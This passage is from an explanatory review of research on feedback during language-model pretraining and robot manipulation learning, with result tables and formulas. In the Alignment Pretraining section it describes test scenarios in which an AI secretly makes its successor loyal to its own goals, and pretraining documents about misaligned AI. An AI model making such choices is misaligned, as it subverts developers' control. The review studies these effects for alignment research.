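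Models trained on only safe text throughout were the least safe under ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need some general knowledge of language before it can learn more than crude rules about harm. Models given the added material earlier also received more of it, but quantity alone cannot explain why intermediate starting points did best.

### Judging the model's own continuations

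Scores for existing text tell a model nothing about the mistakes in its own writing. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, propose a method called Self-Improving Pretraining that adds this kind of feedback. It splits a document into an opening and the 128 tokens that follow. For those 128 tokens, there are up to three kinds of candidate:

- the original text
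- a rewrite by a stronger model that has already finished its training
- one or more continuations by the model in training

A stronger model then scores the candidates for quality, safety or factual accuracy. If the opening is an angry post about a neighbour and the original continues with a threat, the rewrite might suggest talking to the neighbour instead. The opening stays unchanged, so the model learns to respond well to bad material, which it would never see in a cleaned document.

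Tan and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In the first, they continued the pretraining of an existing Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 continuations for each opening, and direct preference optimisation trained it to make the highest-scoring one more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. After a run that trained for quality, an AI judge preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86.3% of the time. A separate run for factual accuracy raised the average score on factual accuracy tests from 42.3 to 57.6, and another for safety raised the safety average from 76.9 to 91.1.

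In the second setting, they gave the same network random weights. The model wrote only one continuation per opening and learned to imitate whichever candidate the judge scored higher. The quality columns below give the percentage of comparisons won against the existing Llama 2 model.

| Training from random weights | Quality, ordinary openings | Quality, unsafe openings | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
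| Original text | 1.3 | 2.4 | 85.2 |
| Rewrites, without a judge | 1.6 | 2.4 | 96.7 |
| Judge chooses between original and rewrite | 5.3 | 25.8 | 96.4 |
| Judge chooses between the model's continuation and rewrite | 32.4 | 12.1 | 97.5 |

Nearly all the improvement in safety came from imitating the rewrites, which requires no judgement of the model's own output. The judge mattered more for quality, but even the best of these models lost about two-thirds of its comparisons on ordinary openings. The safety scores may also overstate how safe the models are, because a model that can barely write rarely produces anything harmful. In another of their experiments, a model began producing meaningless strings of words that still counted as safe.

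Early in training from scratch, the judge rarely chose the model's continuations over human text, because a network with random weights produces gibberish. During this period, the model learned mainly by imitating text, as in ordinary pretraining. Once the model could write, the judge chose its continuations more often. This is the same exploration problem as in Atari and Minecraft, except that here every opening comes with a good example, so the model doesn't have to discover one by chance.

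The results reflect an AI judge's preferences, because people could not have made enough comparisons. Comparing every pair among 16 continuations takes 120 comparisons per opening, and the quality run used 256 openings in each of 2,000 steps. That makes about 61 million comparisons, or 68,000 hours of work at four seconds each. For quality and factual accuracy, GPT-OSS-120B both guided training and graded much of the final output, so some of the gain may come from learning that judge's preferences. The safety runs used a different judge in training.

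### Whether the effects survive later training

Changing pretraining is worthwhile only if it provides a benefit that standard post-training would not have produced anyway. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a benefit by giving four models different pretraining data, then identical supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The pretraining data differed only in its content about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents, such as stories and news articles, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice.

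They then asked the models to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column of results but not those in the second.

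| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The difference between the two models persisted after identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the first set of scenarios, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI.

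However, the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI was better than the ordinary one after post-training. This supports the fourth premise, since later training corrected a tendency that the researchers had deliberately strengthened during pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that when a model has seen more bad behaviour, later training may be able to target that behaviour more easily. That would also fit the poor results of training on safe text alone.

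The post-training was a weak test of what late feedback can do. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, whereas the scenarios concerned deception and power-seeking. Preference pairs about deception and power-seeking might have closed the gap. Each dataset also had only one pretraining run, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it would do in practice.

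*Alignment Pretraining* also did not use preference learning during pretraining. Its models were trained on ordinary text prediction, and nobody scored or compared their outputs. The researchers' views of good behaviour influenced training only through the choice of documents, so the experiment is evidence about how well the effects of pretraining data persist.

### Reinforcement pretraining from models that can already write

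Despite its name, Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The model reasons about what the next token of a text will be, and receives a reward of 1 if its prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The training text came from 4,428 mathematics problems.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a model for reasoning that makes the actual next token more probable:

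$$r = \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text, reasoning}) - \log p_{\text{avg}}(\text{next token} \mid \text{text})$$

Here $p_{\text{avg}}$ comes from a copy of the model that predicts without reasoning and whose weights are a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights. If the reasoning raises the probability of the next token from 20% to 40%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. This method also started from pretrained models, which had 1.7 billion and 12 billion parameters. After identical post-training, the smaller model averaged 42.5 on mathematics and science tests with the method and 39.3 without it.

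Both methods add reinforcement learning near the end of pretraining or after it, and reward the model for accurately predicting existing text. They do not use human preferences, and they are not evidence that reinforcement learning can replace ordinary pretraining.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, measured how much ordinary pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning helps. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and trained the copies by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning could raise accuracy on school problems from about 2% to 18%. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed. By 10 billion, reinforcement learning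 alone matched the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning far more than making the model four times larger did. Developers may therefore be able to introduce rewards much earlier than they do now, provided the model has already been trained on text relevant to the task. However, correct answers to school problems are easy to check, and it is unclear whether people could usefully compare longer answers from a model so early in training.

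### What early feedback costs

Having people judge all the pretraining text directly would be very expensive. Korbak's 3.32 billion tokens are roughly 2.5 billion words, which would take one person reading 250 words a minute about 166,000 hours to read once. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on about 4,500 times as many tokens. Pretraining can therefore use human preferences only through a scorer that generalises from a small sample, and the scorer's errors affect the whole corpus.

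Automatic scoring is more practical. By the standard approximation that Cui and colleagues use, a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to process a token and $6N$ to train on it. If the judge is as large as the model in training and processes each token once, scoring adds about a third to the training compute. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers can reuse the scores in later runs. Spread over ten runs of the same size, scoring would add about 3%. Feedback on the model's own continuations is harder to reuse, because each new model makes different mistakes.

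Developers would also have to choose a standard before they could see its effects. In ordinary preference training, people read the model's answers, notice that it has become evasive or long-winded, and change the instructions to labellers. Early in pretraining, the model can't yet produce answers that would reveal such problems. If a classifier mistook frank medical advice for offensive language, the developer might discover this only after the model had learned the association from billions of tokens.

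Preferences also change after a model is finished, and repeating pretraining to reflect them takes a lot of computing. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for each pretraining run, on models far smaller than those of leading developers. A company that had to repeat pretraining whenever it revised a policy would revise its policies less often. Markers offer some flexibility, since users can choose between text marked "good" and "bad" without retraining, but only for qualities that somebody scored in advance.

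Early feedback is attractive because its effects persist, but that persistence also makes this drawback worse. If pretrained behaviour is hard to correct later, a mistaken value learned in pretraining should be too. None of these experiments instilled one set of preferences during pretraining and then measured how many comparisons it took to replace them with another.

Adding the documents after pretraining may be a compromise that takes less compute. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on a further 1 billion tokens that included their documents about well-behaved AI, before post-training began. The resulting model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout pretraining. At the same compute per token, this extra stage would take about 36 H100-hours instead of 20,000, although the developer would also have to repeat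 the post-training. The model's average score on general tests was two points lower than the ordinary model's, while the model that saw the documents throughout pretraining scored four points lower than the ordinary model.

### Combining early and late feedback

Korbak and colleagues treated early and late feedback as alternatives, and did not test preference fine-tuning on a model that had already received feedback in pretraining. When later researchers gave every model the same post-training, improvements from pretraining usually remained. These included the gains from documents about well-behaved AI, from the safety measures that Sam and colleagues introduced partway through pretraining, and from RLP on reasoning. The two stages can add to each other, at least in these experiments.

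Scores on pretraining text can teach a model to recognise insults or private data across millions of contexts, but they apply to sentences that other people wrote. Comparisons after pretraining apply to the model's own answers, including mistakes that no scorer anticipated. A rule against revealing phone numbers suits pretraining because it is easy to check automatically and unlikely to change. How blunt a model should be with a grieving user is better decided after pretraining, because people can judge this only when they see the model's answers, and the developer may want to revise the decision later.

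## Robots: demonstrations first, feedback afterwards

A robot arm needs many minutes to practise folding shorts 16 times, and someone has to spread the shorts out again after each attempt, whereas a language model can write 16 answers in seconds and a bad answer causes no physical damage. Methods such as DemPref and BRIDGE use demonstrations to make better use of human feedback, but on physical hardware the robot's attempts may be scarcer than the feedback. This strengthens the case for a starting policy, except on tasks that a simulator can reproduce well.

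### What a physical attempt costs

One early system, QT-Opt, learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). At ten seconds per grasp, a single arm would need 67 days without a break. The same number of attempts at a longer task, such as folding shorts, would take more than a year if each took a minute, including the time to lay the shorts out again.

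These difficulties are easy to miss in simulation. Hopper learned its backflip in 70 simulated hours. A real leg would have to jump continuously for about three days, and someone would have to stand it up after every fall. PEBBLE's exploration stage rewards unfamiliar positions, and a real arm would hit the table trying to reach some of them.

Resets also affect the quality of comparisons, because two attempts are easiest to compare if they start from the same arrangement of objects. A simulator can restore an arrangement exactly, but with real objects someone has to put the toast back on the tray at the same angle.

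The need to limit attempts also restricts the choice of algorithm. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) write that proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm for training on a reward model's scores, needs too many attempts to be practical on real robots. This algorithm needs new attempts after each update, so developers of real robots usually choose algorithms that, like PEBBLE's, reuse stored experience, including the demonstrations.

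### Walking from random weights

Legged robots are the main exception to starting with demonstrations. Developers often train a walking policy from random weights in simulation, with a hand-written reward, and then copy it to the robot. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, without demonstrations or human comparisons of gaits. They simulated thousands of copies of the robot on one workstation graphics card. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about 20 minutes for uneven terrain, and the policies then worked on the real robot.

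Walking suits this approach because some random stumbles are better than others, as they were for Christiano's simulated robots. A reward for matching a target speed can therefore guide the policy from the start. Walking is also fairly easy to simulate, since it mostly involves rigid legs pushing against the ground.

Manipulation usually lacks both advantages. An arm that moves at random rarely touches the right object, let alone picks up a spatula and slides it under a slice of toast. Cloth and liquids are hard to simulate accurately, and a policy that relies on cameras also needs realistic images. A developer could write a reward for moving the gripper towards the spatula, but would need many more rules to cover the whole task.

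Training a physical robot's policy from random weights is therefore practical if the policy can practise in a simulator. In that case, human comparisons can replace the hand-written reward, as they did for the drone that learned to fly loops. When the policy has to practise on the robot itself, developers nearly always begin with demonstrations.

### GRAPE: preferences from automatic scores

Many recent manipulation policies are vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a written instruction to the robot's next movements. Developers pretrain them on demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then fine-tune them on demonstrations of the target task.

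Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, added preference fine-tuning to one such model, OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, they repeated four steps:

1. The robot attempts each task many times.
2. A program scores every attempt.
3. The program pairs the best few attempts at each task with the worst few. Five of each would give 25 pairs.
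4. A version of direct preference optimisation makes the better attempt in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the reference policy.

The last step treats a whole attempt as one long answer. If a robot grasps a cup well and then drops it, the comparison covers the whole sequence, so nobody has to judge each movement separately.

The score for an attempt $\zeta$ has three parts:

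$$R(\zeta) = \lambda_1 \log \pi(\zeta) + \lambda_2\, e^{-(C_1 + \dots + C_S)} + \lambda_3\, I_{\text{success}}(\zeta)$$

The weights $\lambda$ set the importance of each part. $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. $C_1$ to $C_S$ are costs for the stages of the task, such as reaching, grasping and placing. A vision-language model divides the task into stages, and a language model writes the cost formulas. If the cost is 0.2 for grasping and 0.5 for placing, the middle part is e^−0.7, or about 0.50. A clumsier grasp with a cost of 1.0 lowers it to 0.22.

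The first part is the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to its own attempt. Zhang and colleagues include it because they think a good attempt should score well with both the outside judge and the model. But this term also favours what the robot already tends to do, so it could lower the score of an unusual solution that works.

On a real robot, supervised fine-tuning alone succeeded in 45% of attempts at familiar tasks, direct preference optimisation on separate steps in 50%, and GRAPE in 67.5%. Across 30 tasks, including some with new objects, backgrounds and instructions, the success rates were 32.3%, 39.3% and 50.3% respectively. GRAPE also improved on supervised fine-tuning in two simulated benchmarks, by much more in one than in the other.

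These results support preference fine-tuning, but the preferences came from formulas and success checks, not people. Every model in the comparison had also learned from demonstrations, so the experiment does not measure how much the starting policy contributed.

### Freeform preferences on a real arm

People compared attempts by Torne and colleagues' real robot, and the results suggest that a good starting policy does not guarantee useful feedback. Suppose one attempt at plating toast uses the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. An annotator who has to choose the better attempt overall may weigh hygiene and success differently from one pair to the next.

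Freeform Preference Learning collects separate preferences for each quality. Annotators watch two complete attempts and compare them on criteria such as speed, smoothness or hygiene, which they can name in their own words. A reward model built on a pretrained vision-language model learns to score an attempt on any named criterion. For the toast task, annotators used 41 different labels across 295 pairs of attempts.

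The policy then learns from good and bad attempts in much the same way as a language model learns from marked text in conditional training. The researchers standardise the scores for each criterion:

$$r_{\text{cond}} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r$ is an attempt's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation for all recorded attempts. If the average speed score is 4 with a standard deviation of 2, an attempt that scores 7 gets the label "speed: 1.5". The policy learns to reproduce each attempt given its labels. To use the robot, the researchers put high scores in the prompt, and the policy produces the kind of movement that went with high scores in training.

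In all four real tasks, the policy started from π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model. The success rates below come from 20 trials per method on each task. The overall preferences column shows a baseline with the same kind of policy training, but its labels recorded only which attempt was better overall. On most tasks it used about as many labels as the freeform method, so its labels covered many more pairs.

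| Real-robot task | Demonstrations | Pairs for freeform method | Cloning alone | Overall preferences | Freeform preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 100 | 325 | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 148 | 295 | 15% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 138 | 239 | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 0 | 250 | 33% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | | | 31% | 34% | 75% |

On average, overall preferences added almost nothing to cloning. Cloning the demonstrations together with the robot's own successful attempts did slightly better, at 37%. The starting policy could produce attempts worth comparing, but asking for an overall preference did not yield enough information from them. With freeform questions, each label also took annotators a little over half as long, because they watched a pair of videos once and then answered several questions about it.

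The annotators' criteria changed as the policy improved. In early rounds of folding shorts, they mostly judged whether the robot completed each fold. Once it folded reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment. They could not have applied these later criteria to a policy with random weights, because it would not have folded the shorts.

The paper's dataset table lists 400 attempts by the robot at the cube task but no demonstrations, although the text says that all the tasks began with some. Cloning's 33% is what one would expect from picking one of three bowls at random. Even without demonstrations of this task, the policy would not have started from scratch, because π0.5 had already learned from other robot data.

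In two simulated tasks, Torne and colleagues trained smaller networks starting from random weights, which they describe as training "from scratch", but these networks still learned from 200 or 300 demonstrations. In a task of sorting two objects in the right order, cloning succeeded 4% of the time, overall preferences 73% to 79%, and freeform preferences 84%. Overall comparisons can therefore work well on some tasks, and their failure on the real arm may depend on how many qualities an annotator has to weigh at once.

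The other simulated task tested whether preferences could teach a policy behaviour that its demonstrations didn't include. In the demonstrations, a nut was placed on the left peg either quickly or slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. With separate preferences for speed and location, the policy learned to place it on the right peg in about 253 time steps, compared with 348 for cloning. This was a new combination of behaviours already present in the demonstrations.

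None of the real-robot baselines started with random weights and learned from preferences alone, so the hardware experiments didn't measure how many attempts and labels pretraining saved. They do show what freeform comparisons add to a pretrained policy.

### Learning from outcomes and corrections

Comparisons are only one way to improve a policy after demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that learns from success and failure, and from experts who take control when the robot makes a mistake. The model starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. Further training on a particular task repeats three steps:

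1. The robot attempts the task, and each attempt gets a label for success or failure. An expert may take over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish the task.
3. The policy trains on all the recorded actions, each with a marker that shows whether it improved the robot's prospects. In use, the researchers ask for actions of the improving kind.

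The marker depends on the advantage of an action:

$$A = \big(r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1}\big) + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $V$ is the value function, $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, and the reward $r$ is −1 for each step. Suppose the value function predicts that a robot making espresso needs another 100 steps, so $V$ is −100. If it predicts 70 more after the next ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 70 + 100, or +20. If the robot spills the coffee during those ten steps and the prediction rises to 150, the advantage is −60. A single label at the end of an attempt can therefore help identify good and bad moments within it.

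This training more than doubled the rate at which real robots completed some of the hardest tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues also report that one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Like the preference experiments, these results show that feedback can improve a policy well beyond its demonstrations.

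But these types of feedback convey different information. A success label shows whether one attempt was good enough. A comparison shows only which of two attempts was better, but it can distinguish a neat fold from a wrinkled one when both would be labeled successes. A correction shows the robot what to do after a particular mistake, which neither labels nor comparisons do. Like a demonstration, it requires someone who can perform the task.

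In simulations by Torne and colleagues, a method based on π∗0.6 sorted the two objects in 17% of attempts, compared with 84% for freeform preferences. Complete successes may have been too rare for the method to learn from. The test used small networks and a few hundred demonstrations, so it does not show how π∗0.6 itself would compare.

### When cloning makes the starting policy too narrow

Demonstrations can leave a policy unable to improve even when its first results look good. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, trace this to the way cloning treats actions that happen to be missing from the data. In a simple setting with a fixed list of actions, the cloned policy is

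$$\pi_{\text{BC}}(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a)}{T(s)}$$

where $T(s)$ is the number of times situation $s$ occurs in the demonstrations, and $T(s,a)$ is the number of times the demonstrator responded with action $a$. Suppose a robot has five ways to approach a cup, and a particular arrangement appears only twice in the data. If the demonstrator approached from the left both times, the clone will always do so, even though the demonstrator might often have approached from above.

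Posterior behavioural cloning estimates what the demonstrator might have done, given how little data there is. If every way of behaving was equally plausible beforehand, the estimate is

$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a) + 1}{T(s) + A}$$

where $A$ is the number of possible actions. The approach from the left now gets 3/7, or 43%, and each of the others gets 14%. If the arrangement had appeared 200 times, with 190 approaches from the left and ten from above, the estimates would be 93% and 5%, almost the same as ordinary cloning. The policy widens only where the demonstrations are few.

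The theoretical version mixes a little of this estimate into the clone. If the estimate has a weight of 5%, the robot would use an approach missing from the two demonstrations about 0.7% of the time, or about once in 140 tries. That is rare enough to do little harm but still gives later training a chance of finding the approach. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture has the same performance guarantee as ordinary cloning, up to a constant factor. Adding the same amount of randomness in every situation works less well, because it also disturbs movements that the demonstrations specify clearly.

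Real movements aren't chosen from a list of five, so the practical method trains a group of networks on different random samples of the demonstrations. Where the networks' predictions differ, the data leave the right movement uncertain. The method adds random variation to the demonstrated movements in proportion to this difference, then trains a policy to copy the results. This stage needs no reinforcement learning.

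To improve the policy afterwards, one of their experiments used a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward if the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives less weight to later rewards. If a successful lift has a reward of 1, a firm grip might have a value of 0.8 and a loose one 0.3. The researchers trained a Q-function on the robot's practice attempts. To control the robot, they sampled several actions from the policy at each step and executed the one with the highest Q-value.

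They tested this on a real robot arm with only ten demonstrations of putting toy corn in a pot. The robot then made 100 practice attempts at that task and another 100 at picking up a banana, which was not in the demonstrations.

| Real-robot task | Ordinary clone | After practice | Posterior clone | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put corn in pot | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
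| Pick up banana | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Each result comes from 20 trials, so the final gap is fairly convincing for the corn and less so for the banana. The simulated results are stronger. Across 16 household manipulation tasks, 2,000 practice attempts raised the ordinary clone's success rate from 22% to 36% and the posterior clone's from 24% to 63%. As in Minecraft, early success was a poor guide to how much a policy could improve.

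The wider policy helped by making a good action available to choose, not by collecting better practice data. In one simulated lifting task, Wagenmaker and colleagues varied which policy practised and which proposed actions afterwards. When the posterior clone proposed the actions, it succeeded about 82% of the time, whichever policy had practised. When the ordinary clone proposed them, it succeeded 68% of the time after its own practice, but only 29% after the posterior clone's.

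Wagenmaker and colleagues used success rewards, so they did not test whether a wider policy would reduce the number of human comparisons needed. A wider policy could give annotators more varied attempts to compare, but they might also have to watch clumsy ones. The theory also guarantees coverage only of what the demonstrator might do, so the policy can still miss movements that no demonstrator would make.

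### The policy benefits more than the Q-function

In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also helps to pretrain the Q-function on the same demonstrations as the policy. They compared two versions of the robot on each of six simulated manipulation tasks. Both started with the same pretrained policy, but one had a pretrained Q-function and the other had a Q-function with random weights.

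The pretrained Q-function gave little or no benefit, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Where it helped at first, the robot with the random Q-function soon caught up. Pretraining the Q-function probably helped so little because the value of an action depends on what the robot does next. Suppose a cloned policy usually drops cans it picks up from the side. Its Q-function might assign a value of 0.2 to a side grip and 0.5 to a top grip. Once the robot has learned through practice to hold cans steadily from the side, the correct values might be 0.9 and 0.6, so the pretrained Q-function would favour the wrong grip.

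Dong and colleagues found this kind of mismatch even when the pretrained policy already succeeded nearly every time. The old and new Q-functions did agree on many actions. Three attempts to correct the Q-function using only the existing data did not help, so the robot needed new experience.

To fix this, they trained several policies on the same demonstrations and let each one practise. The policies approach the task slightly differently, so their combined attempts give the Q-function more alternatives to learn from. This improved fine-tuning performance by an average of 26% over only pretraining the Q-function. The extra practice is easy to get in a simulator, but on a real arm it would use up some of the time that the starting policy was supposed to save.

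Dong's team tested a narrow kind of pretraining, in which the network learns the values of actions under an old policy. Their result does not imply that every network that evaluates behaviour should start with random weights. A Q-function predicts how much reward a particular policy will earn, whereas a reward model represents what people want, which need not change when the robot improves. Torne and colleagues started their reward model from a network already trained on images and text, and Amin and colleagues did the same with their value function. This broader pretraining helps a network recognise a cup or a folded sleeve.

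### Making a trained policy safer

Preferences can also correct a policy that already performs well but behaves dangerously. Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PREFINE* on 12 simulated tasks, such as running, circling and steering towards a goal. They first trained policies to copy high-scoring behaviour without regard to safety. These policies scored well but broke the safety limit on every task.

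They then used 100 safe recordings and 20 unsafe ones for each task. Direct preference optimisation compares each recorded action with the one the current policy generates in the same situation. It treats the recorded action as better if the recording is safe, and the policy's action as better if the recording is unsafe. An extra imitation term keeps the policy close to the safe, high-scoring recordings.

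This produces many comparisons from little data, but some are wrong, since the action the policy proposes may be safer than the one in a safe recording. The researchers found that about 62% of the pairs on one running task still had contradictory labels after 200,000 training steps. The imitation term helps the policy withstand this label noise. When they removed the term, the policy became safer but lost much of its skill within 10,000 steps.

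The table shows results averaged over the 12 tasks. A reward of 1 roughly matches the best recorded behaviour. The last two methods train a new policy on recorded data instead of correcting the existing one.

| Policy | Average reward | Tasks within safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original clone | 0.87 | 0 of 12 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 11 of 12 |
| Preference fine-tuning without the imitation term | 0.44 | 7 of 12 |
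| Cloning of safe recordings only | 0.57 | 6 of 12 |
| SafeDICE, which imitates safe behaviour and avoids unsafe behaviour | 0.54 | 10 of 12 |
| CPQ, which learns a Q-function that penalises unsafe actions | 0.15 | 10 of 12 |

On a walking task, PREFINE took about 1.5 hours, while SafeDICE and CPQ each took more than ten hours on the same hardware. For someone who already has a skilled policy, correcting it was faster and more effective than training a new one with either method. The comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, because PREFINE's time appears to exclude training the original policy.

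PREFINE reduced the reward by about a quarter on average, although Verma and colleagues describe it as keeping expert-level performance. The loss varied widely. A simulated four-legged robot kept its full reward of 0.93 while its safety cost fell from 8.04 to 0.13, below the limit of 1. A rolling ball's reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41.

The safety preferences came from the simulator's built-in costs. Verma and colleagues argue that people would find it easier to say which of two drives was safer than to score each one, but nobody made such judgements in these experiments. A real robot would also need examples of unsafe behaviour. Twenty per task is few in a simulator, but each could be an accident on a road or in an operating theatre.
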